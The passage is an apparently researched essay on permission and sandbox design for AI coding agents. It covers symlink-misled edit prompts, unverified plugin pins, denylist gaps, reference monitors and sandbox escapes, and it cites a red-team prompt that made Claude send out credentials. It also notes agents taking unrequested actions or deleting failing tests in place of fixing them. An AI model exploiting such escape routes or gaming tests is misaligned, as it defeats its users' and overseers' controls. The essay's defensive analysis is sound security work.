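This position has some merit. Once a developer trusts a folder, the project's hooks can run, so a stranger who controls the repository may have simpler ways to do harm than a misleading link. No prompt can make a hostile project safe to trust. The position is also consistent with Anthropic's handling of the deny-rule flaws, because in those cases the agent read a file after the user had refused permission, whereas here the user had given it.

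But the developer approved a different edit. Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information, which a prompt with the wrong file name doesn't supply. The trust dialog doesn't cover the write either, because the developer agreed to trust a folder and the write landed outside it. And if trusting a folder settled every later question, Claude Code would have no reason to ask about individual edits. The prompt is there for actions that the first decision didn't cover, and the developer can't take responsibility for a file that the prompt doesn't mention.

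Anthropic had already done more than its threat model required. It told Wiz that it had added a warning about links to the edit dialog in version 2.1.32, released on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz's report. It described the warning as hardening that followed an internal review. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onward follow links and warn before writing to sensitive files.

Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, although that version came after the warning. The early warning may not have covered the case that Wiz tested, or Wiz may have produced some of its evidence with an older version. Neither company explains the discrepancy. Developers can rely on the warning in recent versions, but it's unclear when it began to work for links like the ones Wiz used.

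### A pinned plugin that wasn't the one installed

A version label can mislead a guard just as a file name can. Coding agents install plugins, which are packages of extra functions, from online marketplaces. A marketplace reviews a plugin's code once and then pins the plugin to that version, so the author can't change it without a new review. The pin is a commit hash, a 40-character string that git, the usual version-tracking system, calculates for one exact snapshot of the code.

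Pinning is meant to close the gap between check and use. If a reviewer reads the code in March and a developer installs it in June, the hash is supposed to guarantee that nothing has changed in between. In September 2026, researchers at the company Air Security reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned snapshot but never checked which one they had received (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*).

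The request could go wrong because git accepts almost any text as the name of a branch, which is a movable label for a line of work. A branch can therefore have the reviewed snapshot's hash as its name but contain different code. In the procedure that Claude Code, Codex and Copilot used, git used the branch instead of the snapshot, so the agent installed the unreviewed code and reported that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the right snapshot, but a later step could replace it before the code reached the disk.

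The victim didn't have to click on anything. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* explains that the agents repeat the same procedure when they update plugins, which Claude Code and Codex do in the background by default. Someone who had chosen a reviewed plugin from a trusted marketplace could therefore receive different code months later. The attacker still needed to control the plugin's repository, either as its original author or by taking it over.

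Air Security argues that this condition is easy to meet. In separate research, it found 925 skills, reaching 134,000 agents, whose original maintainers no longer controlled the repositories. A plugin of its own had also spread to more than 26,000 agents. The company calls the whole chain "proven end to end", which overstates the case. It demonstrated the pinning flaw in all four agents and had evidence of takeovers, but as reported these came from different studies. Air Security also sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers. The flaw itself is not in doubt, since Anthropic and OpenAI both fixed it.

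The fix is a short check. After fetching the plugin, the agent checks which snapshot is on the disk and stops if its hash differs from the pin. Anthropic added the fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI added it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft hadn't released one for Copilot. Google is retiring Gemini CLI and won't fix it. It advises users to move to Antigravity, which has no plugin pinning of this kind.

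According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub responded that its platform blocks branch names that imitate commit hashes. The researchers pointed out that Copilot also accepts repositories from other hosts. Help Net Security names Bitbucket and privately run git servers among those that allow such names. GitHub's rule is sound, but it protects only plugins hosted on GitHub. A check inside the agent would cover plugins from any host, because every plugin passes through the agent before it runs.

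### When the text of a command is the only evidence

Deny rules for shell commands can also fail when the harness parses every command correctly. A rule matches the form of a command, but the developer usually wants to block an effect, which many programs can produce. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 published denylists with a tool called ShellSieve. Across seven kinds of file operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists meant to block a given kind missed at least one command that performs it.

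A list counts as "fragile" here if it has even one omission, which is a strict standard. Chen and Lin conclude that such a list gives no effective protection. That is reasonable for an attacker who can read the list and choose a command it omits. It is less convincing for an ordinary mistake, which will probably involve the most familiar command, and the list's author is most likely to have included that one. The percentages count lists with gaps, so they don't measure how often an agent would run a command that its list omits.

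ShellSieve's results are probably not exaggerated. It used a language model to propose commands, then ran each one in a sandbox and checked whether it had the predicted effect on a test file. This removes wrong guesses but can't find commands that the model never proposed, so the true rates could be higher. ShellSieve left out network access because it was harder to test.

Experts make the same kind of omission. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, and it sends any command that uses one of them to the classifier, even if the user has a rule allowing it. Chen and Lin found that this list was also incomplete and reported the gap to Anthropic.

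Longer lists would help only up to a point. To close the gaps in a list that blocks reading certain files, a developer would have to add 217 commands on average. Many of those have ordinary uses, so blocking them would interrupt harmless work, and the next program the developer installs might need another entry. The study's statistics suggest that developers leave out some commands because they don't know them and others because they want to keep using them, and a better list can correct only the first kind of omission.

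### One resolver or several

The six assistants in Wiz's study came from six companies. If each independently had a 5% chance of this fault, the figure used earlier for illustration, the chance of all six having it would be about 1 in 64 million. Even at 50% each, it would be 1 in 64. A better explanation is that links are a hard case of the kind Eckhardt and Lee described.

Unix programmers have known about the danger of links for decades, so avoiding the fault doesn't require advanced knowledge. But the ordinary functions for opening a file follow links without warning, so a programmer who takes no extra precautions gets a tool that works in every normal test and still has the fault. Git's preference for a branch name is a similar default. Some makers may also have copied from each other, as OpenAI did with the names of Claude Code's hook events. But Gemini CLI's failure to verify its plugins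 came from a different mechanism than the failures in the other three agents, so copied code is unlikely to explain that case.

A second guard from another team may therefore miss the same attacks if it also relies on file names, and an attacker might be able to use one malicious repository against several products.

A maker could instead build one resolver, a component that works out which file a name leads to and passes the result to every guard and to the tool that performs the action. The rule would then match the real file, the prompt would show its path, and the classifier would judge that same file. If the resolver mishandled some kind of link, one repair would correct every route that used it. Claude Code needed fixes to its deny rules in two versions and a warning in its edit dialog in a third. A single resolver might have reduced those to one change, though it isn't clear from the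 advisories how much code these guards already shared.

The drawback is that an error in the shared resolver also affects every route. Suppose a link leads to a second link, and the resolver follows only the first. The deny rule, the user and the classifier would all check the wrong path, so guards that ought to back each other up would all fail on the same request. If each guard had its own resolver, one of them might follow the second link and stop the action.

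That argument for separate resolvers holds only if they make different mistakes, and Wiz's results suggest they often wouldn't. Each resolver also has to be fixed separately, and a developer can't easily tell which are up to date. On this evidence, a shared resolver is the better choice for file names, provided its makers test it on chains of links, links to folders, and links that change while a prompt is open. A sandbox can still check shell commands separately, because the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to the file a process actually reaches.

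A resolver can't simply reject every link, since many ordinary projects contain them. The harness can look up where a link leads and compare a plugin's hash with the pin, but no component can reliably predict from its text what a command or script will do, because that may depend on its input, the time of day or a file that doesn't exist yet.

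## One component that decides everything

A shared resolver only works out which file a name refers to. In a unified permission design, one component also decides whether the agent may use that file, and makes every other permission decision. The idea goes back to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and had to assume that one of them might write a program to reach files they weren't cleared to see. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do.

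Anderson set three requirements for the combination of hardware and software that does the checking. Nobody must be able to tamper with it, the system must always invoke it, and it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured. The case for a unified design depends on all three. If an agent can change the component, or some actions never reach it, its correct decisions protect very little. If it is too large to analyse, nobody knows whether its decisions are correct.

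Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory. But the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check didn't always apply. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't meet the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it in several exercises.

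A coding agent's harness has much the same problem. If the monitor is the code that matches permission rules, a script can bypass it by opening a file directly. If the monitor is the whole harness, it is probably too large for anyone to analyse completely.

### The principles of 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection. One is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design small and simple. Ordinary use doesn't reveal most faults in protection, because ordinary users don't try to open files they shouldn't. Someone has to inspect the code line by line to find them, which is practical only if there isn't much of it.

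Another principle is complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder apply to start-up, recovery and shutdown as well as normal operation. Claude Code once violated it by running a project's code before enforcing permissions.

They also recommend fail-safe defaults, in which the system refuses everything except what the policy allows. A mistake in a list of allowed actions tends to cause a refusal, which someone soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed. The gaps Chen and Lin found in published denylists are mistakes of the second kind.

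Of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, separation of privilege comes closest to defence in depth. They prefer a lock that needs two keys, like a bank's safe-deposit box, because no single accident or deception is then enough to open it. Defence in depth isn't among the eight, although Fokou (2026) credits them with it in *PARALLAX*, a proposal for making agents safer, and defines it as several independent layers that protect against different failures. Smith (2012) compared the 1975 list with later ones and included defence in depth in a list of his own.

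One permission component can require both a matching allow rule and the user's approval, so separation of privilege doesn't require two separately written components. Saltzer and Schroeder also allow for redundancy. They mention cross-checks that keep a system secure when hardware or software fails, and warn that concentrating on mechanisms that seem impossible to defeat can create false confidence.

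One of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least common mechanism, counts against a unified design. It means minimising what all users share and depend on, since a mistake in a shared mechanism can harm everyone. This hardly affects a developer working alone, but a company might use one permission component for thousands of people with different needs. Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so this conflict doesn't rule out a shared component, but its makers have to check it more carefully than they would a guard that covers one route.

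### Whether every operation meets a check

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, shows how hard it is to ensure that a check always runs. In *Linux Security Module Framework*, Wright, Cowan and colleagues noted that researchers had produced many access control mechanisms but didn't agree on which was best. According to *Linux Security Modules*, in the kernel documentation, the solution came from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who described a framework in which the kernel has a common set of hooks and a replaceable module supplies the security policy. These hooks are fixed points in the kernel's code where it calls the module to check whether an operation is allowed, unlike hooks in coding agents, which are scripts that users write.

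This arrangement keeps the decision in one place, but the kernel's developers still have to put a hook in front of every operation that needs one. If they miss an operation, even a perfect module can't block it.

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, looked for missing hooks with CQUAL, a tool that analyses source code without running it. They identified the kernel objects that needed protection and checked whether a hook covered each operation on them. With this method, they could verify complete mediation for key kernel data structures. They also found some potential vulnerabilities, one of which they showed to be exploitable.

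The framework was still new in 2002, so this result is weak evidence about Linux today. But it shows that sharing one decision component doesn't guarantee complete mediation. The design still had an advantage over the scattered checks in the Android studies. Linux's designers had a clear rule that every sensitive operation needs a hook, so a tool could search for violations directly instead of comparing routes to find suspicious differences. Zhang and colleagues distinguish complete mediation from complete authorisation, which requires the hook to check the right permission. CQUAL could test that too, but only if someone first wrote down which permission each operation needed.

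Where to put the checks is a trade-off. If a system checks every request as it crosses from a program into the kernel, it is fairly easy to verify that none goes unchecked. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, say that checks deeper inside the kernel are more secure and faster, but that their coverage is harder to verify. One likely reason they are more secure is that the kernel has by then worked out which file a name refers to. A harness can similarly check each tool call as it arrives or check the file just before the tool opens it.

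### Proving that the decisions are correct

If the component is small enough, its makers can use proofs as well as tests to check it. Amazon's Cedar is an open-source language for writing permission policies, and its engine decides whether to allow each request. The engine refuses a request unless a policy permits it, and a policy that forbids the request overrides any that permit it. Cedar's developers modelled the engine in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that the model always follows these rules.

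Applications run a different version, written in Rust, so a proof about the model doesn't automatically apply to it. To check that the two agree, the developers run both on large numbers of random policies and requests and compare the answers. This can reveal a difference but can't prove that none remains.

An engine proved to work this way would have prevented the Claude Code fault in which a hook's request for a prompt overrode a deny rule, provided the harness sent both decisions to it. But the proof doesn't cover the input the harness sends. If the harness sends the path `latest.log` and the tool then follows a link and opens `tuesday.log`, the engine will have checked the wrong file, even though its decision about `latest.log` was correct.

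### AC4A: subtracting permissions from needs

In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) present a permission framework for agents that use applications through APIs or a web browser. They treat the agent as untrusted but trust the framework, the applications and the permissions the user grants. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for January. Resources form a tree, so permission for a year includes its months and days.

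Suppose an agent asks a calendar for all events from 1 January to 15 February, and the user has granted access only to January:

1. The framework intercepts the call before it reaches the calendar.
2. The calendar's own "permission function" works out what the call needs, which is permission to read those 46 days.
3. The framework goes through the user's permissions for reading and subtracts what each one covers, using a "difference function" that the calendar also supplies.
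4. The January permission covers 31 days, so 15 remain and the framework refuses the call. It would allow the call only if nothing remained.

The user's dashboard then shows the missing permission. Depending on the setting, the agent can ask the user for it, look for a workaround, or have a language model draft a permission for the user to approve. In a fourth mode, called YOLO, the language model grants missing permissions by itself until the call succeeds. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond keeping a log.

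Saltzer and Schroeder described the underlying problem, which is that whether a person could ever read a file depends on more than their current permissions. It also depends on whether they can change the permissions, or change who is allowed to change them. In YOLO mode, an agent that can't read the February file now can read it after a retry.

The difference function can return more than what is really missing, which causes some needless refusals but is safe. Sharma and Grossman claim that the check is sound as long as the function never returns anything outside the original need. That condition isn't sufficient. A function that always returned nothing would satisfy it, and the framework would then allow every call. For the check to be safe, the function must return at least everything that the agent needs and doesn't have:

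Need ∖ Have ⊆ difference(Need, Have)

Here ∖ means "without" and ⊆ means "is contained in". The function in the paper's first case study, which protects the history of a tic-tac-toe game, meets this condition. But an application developer who relied on the published condition could write a function that lets the agent read data the user never shared.

The sample permission function for a calendar has a similar weakness. It checks the name of a call for words such as "create" or "edit" and treats any other call as a read. A call named `delete_event` would therefore need only read permission. The code is an illustration, and the example calendar may have no such call, but Sharma and Grossman give deleting from a calendar as an example of something an application should identify as a write. A fail-safe version would refuse any call it didn't recognise, and they suggest a conservative default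 like this for unmapped calls.

For web pages, AC4A hides protected elements from the agent but leaves everything else visible by default. This is convenient because most headings and menus contain nothing private, but a redesigned page could expose data until someone updates the list of protected elements.

In the tic-tac-toe study, the framework blocks access to the history until the user grants permission to read it, and still blocks deleting a game after that. The study shows how the mechanism works on a simple case, but doesn't measure how many attacks the framework would stop or how often it would interrupt useful work. Michael and Roesner don't count AC4A's enforcement as deterministic, because the functions that applications supply could use AI.

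### FORGE, Progent and the Open Agent Passport

Other systems express the policy in a formal language. FORGE uses Datalog, in which a policy consists of facts and rules for drawing conclusions from them. For example, a team could write a rule that forbids an upload if its destination is outside the company and the agent has read a customer's file. The harness would record both facts, and the engine would conclude that the upload is forbidden.

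According to Rashidi, FORGE enforces its policies through a reference monitor based on aspect-oriented programming, a technique for attaching the same code to many points in a program without editing each one. Programmers are then less likely to forget a check, but someone still has to specify the points correctly. Michael and Roesner note that FORGE's makers analysed its architecture formally but didn't verify the implementation.

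They classify FORGE's enforcement as deterministic because it uses a language model only where the user's enforcement code explicitly calls for one. They also list FORGE as having formal policies, deterministic enforcement and a low burden on the user, which contradicts their conclusion that no system has all three.

Progent also has a formal policy language and deterministic enforcement, and it lets users choose among three responses to a violation. Unlike AC4A, it doesn't trust the providers of outside tools. This is safer for a coding agent that connects to servers run by strangers, because a dishonest provider could describe a deletion as a read.

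The most striking result is for the Open Agent Passport, which, like the other systems, checks a tool call against a policy before the call runs. Rashidi reports that attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time without a strict policy and 0% of the time with one. Its developers say this result depends on nobody having compromised the enforcement framework, which amounts to assuming that the framework meets Anderson's first requirement.

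The result supports the view that a deterministic check can still stop an attack after the model has been fooled. It is less informative about how useful the agent remains, because a policy that refused every tool call would also reduce the attackers' success to 0%. To judge the policy, a team would need to know what share of ordinary tasks the agent can still complete under it. The comparison also combines the effects of a reliable enforcer and a strict policy, so a team that installs the same enforcer with a looser policy shouldn't expect the same result.

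### If the one component fails

A fault in a single permission component can expose everything at once, which is a strong objection when the component guards several unrelated secrets.

The objection is weaker when several routes lead to the same secret. With four routes and the illustrative figures used earlier, the shared component would be the worse choice only if it were more than about 3.7 times as likely to be faulty as each separate check. Its makers can also concentrate their reviews and tests on one piece of code. AC4A's soundness condition shows why this is necessary: an error in the reasoning behind a shared component could affect every application that follows it.

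A maker can also put several checks inside one component. In Fokou's design, a trusted engine runs in a separate process from the model and judges every tool call. Fixed rules handle most calls, and classifiers and a language model handle those that need more judgement. Fokou assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, so the test sent harmful tool calls directly to the engine. In its default configuration, the engine blocked 277 of 280 attacks (98.9%) and raised no false alarms. In its strictest configuration, it blocked all 280.

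This is a sensible way to test a permission component, because it doesn't give the engine credit for attacks that the model would have refused. But even if the 280 attacks had been a random sample, blocking all of them would only show, at 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is no higher than about 1.1%. A real attacker wouldn't choose attacks at random. Anderson had similarly argued that if experts hired to break into a computer fail, the only safe conclusion is that the system's security is unknown. The checks in Fokou's engine also share the code that receives each call and carries out the verdict, so a fault there could make all of them useless.

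### A correct engine with the wrong policy

Policy-author error occurs when whoever writes the policy allows something they didn't intend to, or forbids something they wanted to allow. An engine with no faults will still enforce the mistake. Suppose the chance of a serious fault is 1% in the engine and 5% in the policy, and the two are independent. The chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%. Proving the engine correct would reduce that only to 5%.

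Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users make errors when they have to translate their idea of what needs protecting into a very different language. Datalog is such a language for most developers. Michael and Roesner list FORGE and AC4A among the systems that let users write permissions in ordinary language, but something else then has to do the translation. AC4A uses a language model and shows the user the resulting permission before adding it. This helps only if the user can tell whether the formal permission matches what they meant.

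Users can misread even simple permissions. Suppose an AC4A user has allowed an agent to read October and, separately, the whole year. If the user removes the October permission, the agent can still read October because the permission for the year covers it. A user looking at the shorter list might think the agent had lost that access.

An overly strict policy tends to get corrected because the agent stops and someone complains, but nobody complains when a policy is too loose. AC4A's dashboard shows the user which permission to add after a refusal, but a successful call doesn't show whether the user has granted too much. A policy may therefore become looser over months of use without anyone deciding to loosen it.

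Separate guards protect better against policy mistakes if different people write their policies, because a second author might not repeat the first one's mistake. But a unified design may allow a tool to analyse the whole policy. Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for a tool to compare two versions of a policy and find requests that only the new one allows. This could warn a team that a small edit has opened a whole folder, though someone still has to decide whether that was intended.

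### Effects and purposes

A permission component has to determine what an action will do. This is straightforward for a tool that reads one named file, and AC4A shows how a permission function could turn the file's path into a resource. A permission function for `npm test` would be much harder to write. It would have to predict every file the test script opens, or require permission for everything the script could reach.

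Anderson's panel had seen a similar difference between fixed queries and general programming. It thought a secure query system was feasible on an existing commercial computer if the monitor checked every reference to the database and users couldn't write programs. Allowing them to program made the problem much harder. An agent limited to booking flights resembles the query system. A coding agent has to run code it has just written, so its makers can't forbid programming without making it much less useful.

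They can instead control the effects, as a sandbox does. Rashidi also describes YoloFS, whose paper reviews 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. YoloFS stages an agent's changes in the file system and uses snapshots to correct mistakes. The harness can then examine what a command changed before making the change permanent. Like OpenCode's snapshots, though, YoloFS can't undo the leak of a password.

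Knowing an action's effects still isn't enough if a permitted action serves a harmful purpose. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that AC4A can keep an agent's actions within its permissions but can't ensure that the agent performs the correct action. An agent with permission to edit a project can delete a failing test instead of fixing the fault. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and found that none of the access-control papers in the survey dealt with this behaviour.

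Narrower permissions limit the damage. PORTICO, another system in the survey, gives an agent permission for one part of a task and withdraws it when the agent finishes that part. An agent that was allowed to edit the login code can't change it later while updating the documentation.

Narrow permissions don't prevent harm that comes from combining reasonable steps. A developer may want the agent to read a configuration file that contains a password, and also to send a bug report to an outside website, but not to put the password in the report. Information flow control addresses this by labelling data when the agent reads it and carrying the label through later steps, so that the engine can refuse to send private data to a public site. Fokou includes such labels in PARALLAX.

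These labels are difficult to apply to a language model, though. Once the model has read the password, anything it writes might contain the password, perhaps in a different form. If the harness labels all later output as private, the agent can't send even a harmless bug report. If the harness labels only text that looks like the password, it may miss a disguised copy.

Smith considered complete mediation "sensible but obsolete" for a related reason. In a modern network, firewalls, spam filters and antivirus programs each make part of the security decision, and none of them has enough information to make all of it. The objection is weaker for a developer's own machine, where every attempt to open a file goes through the kernel. But the kernel doesn't receive the developer's instructions to the agent. The harness receives them but can't determine which files a script will open.

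## One policy applied in several places

A team can combine a unified design with defence in depth. It can write one policy, have one component work out what the policy means for each action, and enforce the result through several guards that work by different methods. Developers can still read the policy in one place, and a coding error in one guard won't necessarily expose everything the policy protects.

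In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) describe a product of this kind from their company, ARYA Labs. Its decision point runs in a separate process from the agent, so the agent can't alter it from within its own program. Requests pass through four enforcement points: one in the web server, one in the application, one at each tool call and one in the library that the agent uses to send requests. Each can refuse a request and covers a different gap. For example, the web server's check catches requests that skip the application. The software won't build if any of the four is missing. A background program also looks for allowed actions that didn't pass through the expected points.

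Four enforcement points don't guarantee protection against a wrong decision, though. As Dobrin and Chmiel point out, if the decision point approved every request without consulting the policy, all four would let the action through. Their product keeps a signed log from which an outsider can recompute what each decision should have been, but the fault can be found this way only after the action has run. To stop the action, an enforcement point must be able to recognise it as forbidden without asking the decision point.

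### The secrets rule in three forms

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent never to read or send the project's `.env` file, which holds a database password. No single guard can enforce all of that, so the developer needs a tool rule, a sandbox restriction on files and a restriction on network access.

The tool rule stops the file tool from opening the file. This also keeps the password from the company that runs the model, because the harness sends the model whatever the file tool returns. But the rule doesn't stop a test script from opening the file itself.

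The sandbox restriction covers that script and any program it starts. In Claude Code it has to be set explicitly, because the default lets sandboxed commands read almost the whole computer, including cloud credential files. The restriction doesn't cover the file tool, hooks or tool servers on the developer's machine, which all run outside the sandbox.

The network restriction matters when there are copies of the password outside the file, such as in an old log, a backup with another name or a message the developer typed. The tool rule and the file restriction protect only one path, so they miss these copies. The network restriction doesn't have to recognise the password, because it only checks the destination against a list.

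The table shows how the three would work in Claude Code.

| Attempt | Tool rule | Sandbox file limit | Sandbox network limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file tool opens the secrets file | Stops it | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| A test script opens the file | Misses it | Stops it | Doesn't apply |
| A command sends a copied password to an unknown site | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |
| A command sends a copied password to an approved site | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
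| A local tool server reads the file and sends it | Misses it | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher at the company emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary set-up steps and an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. A sandbox limit on either file access or network access would have stopped the transfer regardless of who gave the instruction. The exercise tested only one prompt, so it doesn't give a general success rate for such attacks.

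Data leaks through approved sites are harder to prevent. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can't run without Anthropic's own servers, so its list of approved sites includes them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload other files through those servers to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain allows every function available there, and added a proxy that rejects requests made with any key other than the user's. A coding agent has the same problem if it downloads packages from a site that also accepts uploads. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks only the site's name and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload.

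The file restriction can also be too strict. Many projects load their secrets file when the tests start, so blocking it would make every test fail. The tool rule can keep the file from the model while letting the tests use it, but the sandbox can't distinguish a test's legitimate read from a read by a script that prints the password. The developer can give the tests a file of dummy passwords. Otherwise the sandbox has to allow the read, and a failing test might print the real password in output that the model receives.

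### Turning one rule into several

The developer's rule has to be translated into these forms, and doing this by hand is risky even within one product. In a project's permission rules, Claude Code treats a path that begins with a single slash as starting from the project folder, but in the sandbox settings the same path starts from the root of the filesystem. If a developer copies `/config/secrets.env` from the permission rules to the sandbox settings, the sandbox rule will probably point to a file that doesn't exist.

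Claude Code can do this translation itself. It copies file paths from its permission rules into the sandbox's configuration and adds the domains in its web-fetching rules to the sandbox's network limits. The translation works in only one direction. According to Anthropic, a path denied only in the sandbox settings remains open to the file tool, and the sandbox's list of domains doesn't limit the web tool. The developer should therefore write the secrets rule as a permission rule and turn on the sandbox, which is off by default.

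Small differences in a rule's wording still matter. A developer can let Claude Code fetch any web page either by allowing the web-fetching tool by name or by allowing it for all domains with a wildcard. According to Anthropic, only the wildcard form also adds its domains to the sandbox's list of allowed domains, which lets shell commands access the network too.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a different approach, still in beta, for Codex. A permission profile is one named policy that covers both file and network access for the commands Codex runs. It can make a project writable but deny access to every `.env` file inside it, and the operating system's sandbox enforces these rules. One profile therefore supplies two of the three forms of the secrets rule. External tool servers, connected apps, the browser and commands the user has approved to run outside the sandbox have their own controls.

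Of the other agents compared earlier, OpenCode, Pi and locally run Hermes have no operating-system sandbox of their own to pass a rule to.

Codex translates a permission profile differently depending on the operating system. On Linux and Windows, it may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and the developer sets how many folders deep it looks. With a depth of three, it could miss a secrets file four folders down. Files created after the search presumably aren't covered either. OpenAI doesn't mention this step for macOS, so the same profile might protect different files on a Mac than on a Linux or Windows machine.

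Codex normally ignores a profile if the older sandbox setting appears in any configuration file it loads, and uses the older settings instead. One forgotten line could therefore disable a correctly written secrets rule. An organisation can prevent this by centrally managing which profiles its users may choose.

Codex and Claude Code handle exceptions to a denial differently. In a Codex profile, a narrower entry overrides a broader one, so a developer can deny the Documents folder but allow one folder inside it. In Claude Code's permission rules, an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. Claude Code's sandbox settings do allow exceptions for reading, but Anthropic says that denying writes takes precedence over allowing them. A team that copied its policy from one agent to the other could get opposite results for the same folder.

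Some translation errors are easy to notice because they make commands fail. When a developer runs the whole of Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox on Linux, write permission applies only to paths that already exist, so a command that needs a new folder fails and the developer soon finds out why. A denial that the harness fails to pass on is harder to notice, because there is no error message and work continues as usual.

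The products also differ in what they do when they can't enforce the policy. OpenAI says Codex refuses to run a command if the platform's sandbox can't apply the selected profile. As of June 2026, if the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran commands without it. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start instead.

### Four routes with a shared check in front

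In the earlier example, four routes with separate checks gave a searching actor an 18.5% chance of finding one open, and a single shared check gave 5%. If the shared check is placed in front of the four separate ones, the actor needs a fault in the shared check and at least one open route behind it. If the faults are independent, the chance is 0.05 × 0.185, or about 0.93%. Two separate checks on every route would give almost the same result, about 1%, but the developers would have to maintain eight checks instead of five.

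The 0.93% figure holds only if each route's check can detect the forbidden action by itself. If the checks only enforce the shared component's decision, they cannot catch a wrong one. All five parts then have to work, and the chance of an open route is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, which is higher than with four separate checks.

Claude Code's sandbox can provide a real second check on shell commands. It has its own list of denied paths, so it can block access to a file even when a permission rule has failed to recognise the command. The file tool has no such check.

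The benefit is smaller when the faults are correlated. A programmer who overlooks symbolic links in the shared check may overlook them in the route checks too. The next table assumes that a fault in the shared check makes a fault in each route check more likely, but that the four route checks are otherwise independent.

| Chance that a route check is faulty when the shared check is faulty | Searching actor's chance of success |
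|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.93% |
| 20% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 5% |

Adding the route checks never makes the result worse than the shared check alone. But most of their benefit disappears well before the faults are fully dependent, because the actor needs only one of the four routes.

The policy is another shared source of error, since every guard enforces the same text. Suppose the developer has named the wrong file in 2% of installations, and the shared component has some other fault in 3%. The wrong file name defeats every guard, but with the other faults the actor must still find an open route. The total failure rate is 2% + 3% × 0.185, or about 2.6%. Better code in the route checks could never reduce it below 2%.

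### A limit on effects

Permission rules, classifiers and users all try to predict what a command will do, but a sandbox doesn't have to. When a process tries to open the secrets file, the operating system receives a request for that file, whichever program made the request and however the model wrote the command. This holds even for commands that a denylist omits.

That makes a sandbox a different kind of protection from a second list or classifier. It isn't affected by an unusual spelling or a command too long for the harness to analyse. Anthropic says the boundary holds even if an allowed command "does more than its name suggests". The actions that are hard for a sandbox, such as harmful changes to files the agent is supposed to edit, are mostly different from those that are hard for a text rule.

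A sandbox can also replace many prompts. The estimate of 84% fewer prompts mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which describes the company's internal use of Claude Code. The post doesn't say how many employees took part, for how long, or how the company counted prompts. Anthropic's engineers may do different work from other developers. The figure measures interruptions, so it can't show whether the commands that ran without a prompt were safe.

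Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. A developer who saves time by answering fewer permission prompts may therefore spend some of it adjusting settings.

Exceptions to the sandbox can make protection depend on the developer's judgement again. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may propose running it again outside, which normally requires the developer's approval. A developer who approves without reading could undo the protection. Strict sandbox mode removes this option, though commands the developer has listed as exceptions still run outside the sandbox.

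The first version of Cowork avoided the problem by running the whole agent inside a virtual machine, with no process outside that could grant an exception. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the part that calls the model outside and kept code execution inside. Anthropic says this change had little effect on security.

A sandbox limits the process inside it, but other programs may use the files that the process leaves behind. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports Pillar Security's research on Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could escape without breaking the sandbox, by writing something inside the project that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

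According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, researchers reported seven findings, and Cursor and OpenAI fixed flaws in their products. Google considered its two Antigravity flaws hard to exploit and didn't fix them. An attack depends on a developer trusting a malicious repository, which limits the risk somewhat, but developers often open unfamiliar repositories.

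Code that the agent wrote can get around the secrets rule if a program outside the sandbox runs it. Neither sandbox limit applies to the code in that case, so it can read the secrets file and send it anywhere. For this reason, OpenAI warns developers to be careful about letting Codex write to scripts, build steps and start-up files. Codex's built-in profile for editing projects also makes the folders that hold git's data and Codex's settings read-only.

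A longer list of protected files would help, but it could have the same kind of gaps as a list of forbidden commands. Moving the editor and its extensions into the same container as the agent would address the cause more directly. The developer would then have to keep real passwords out of that container.

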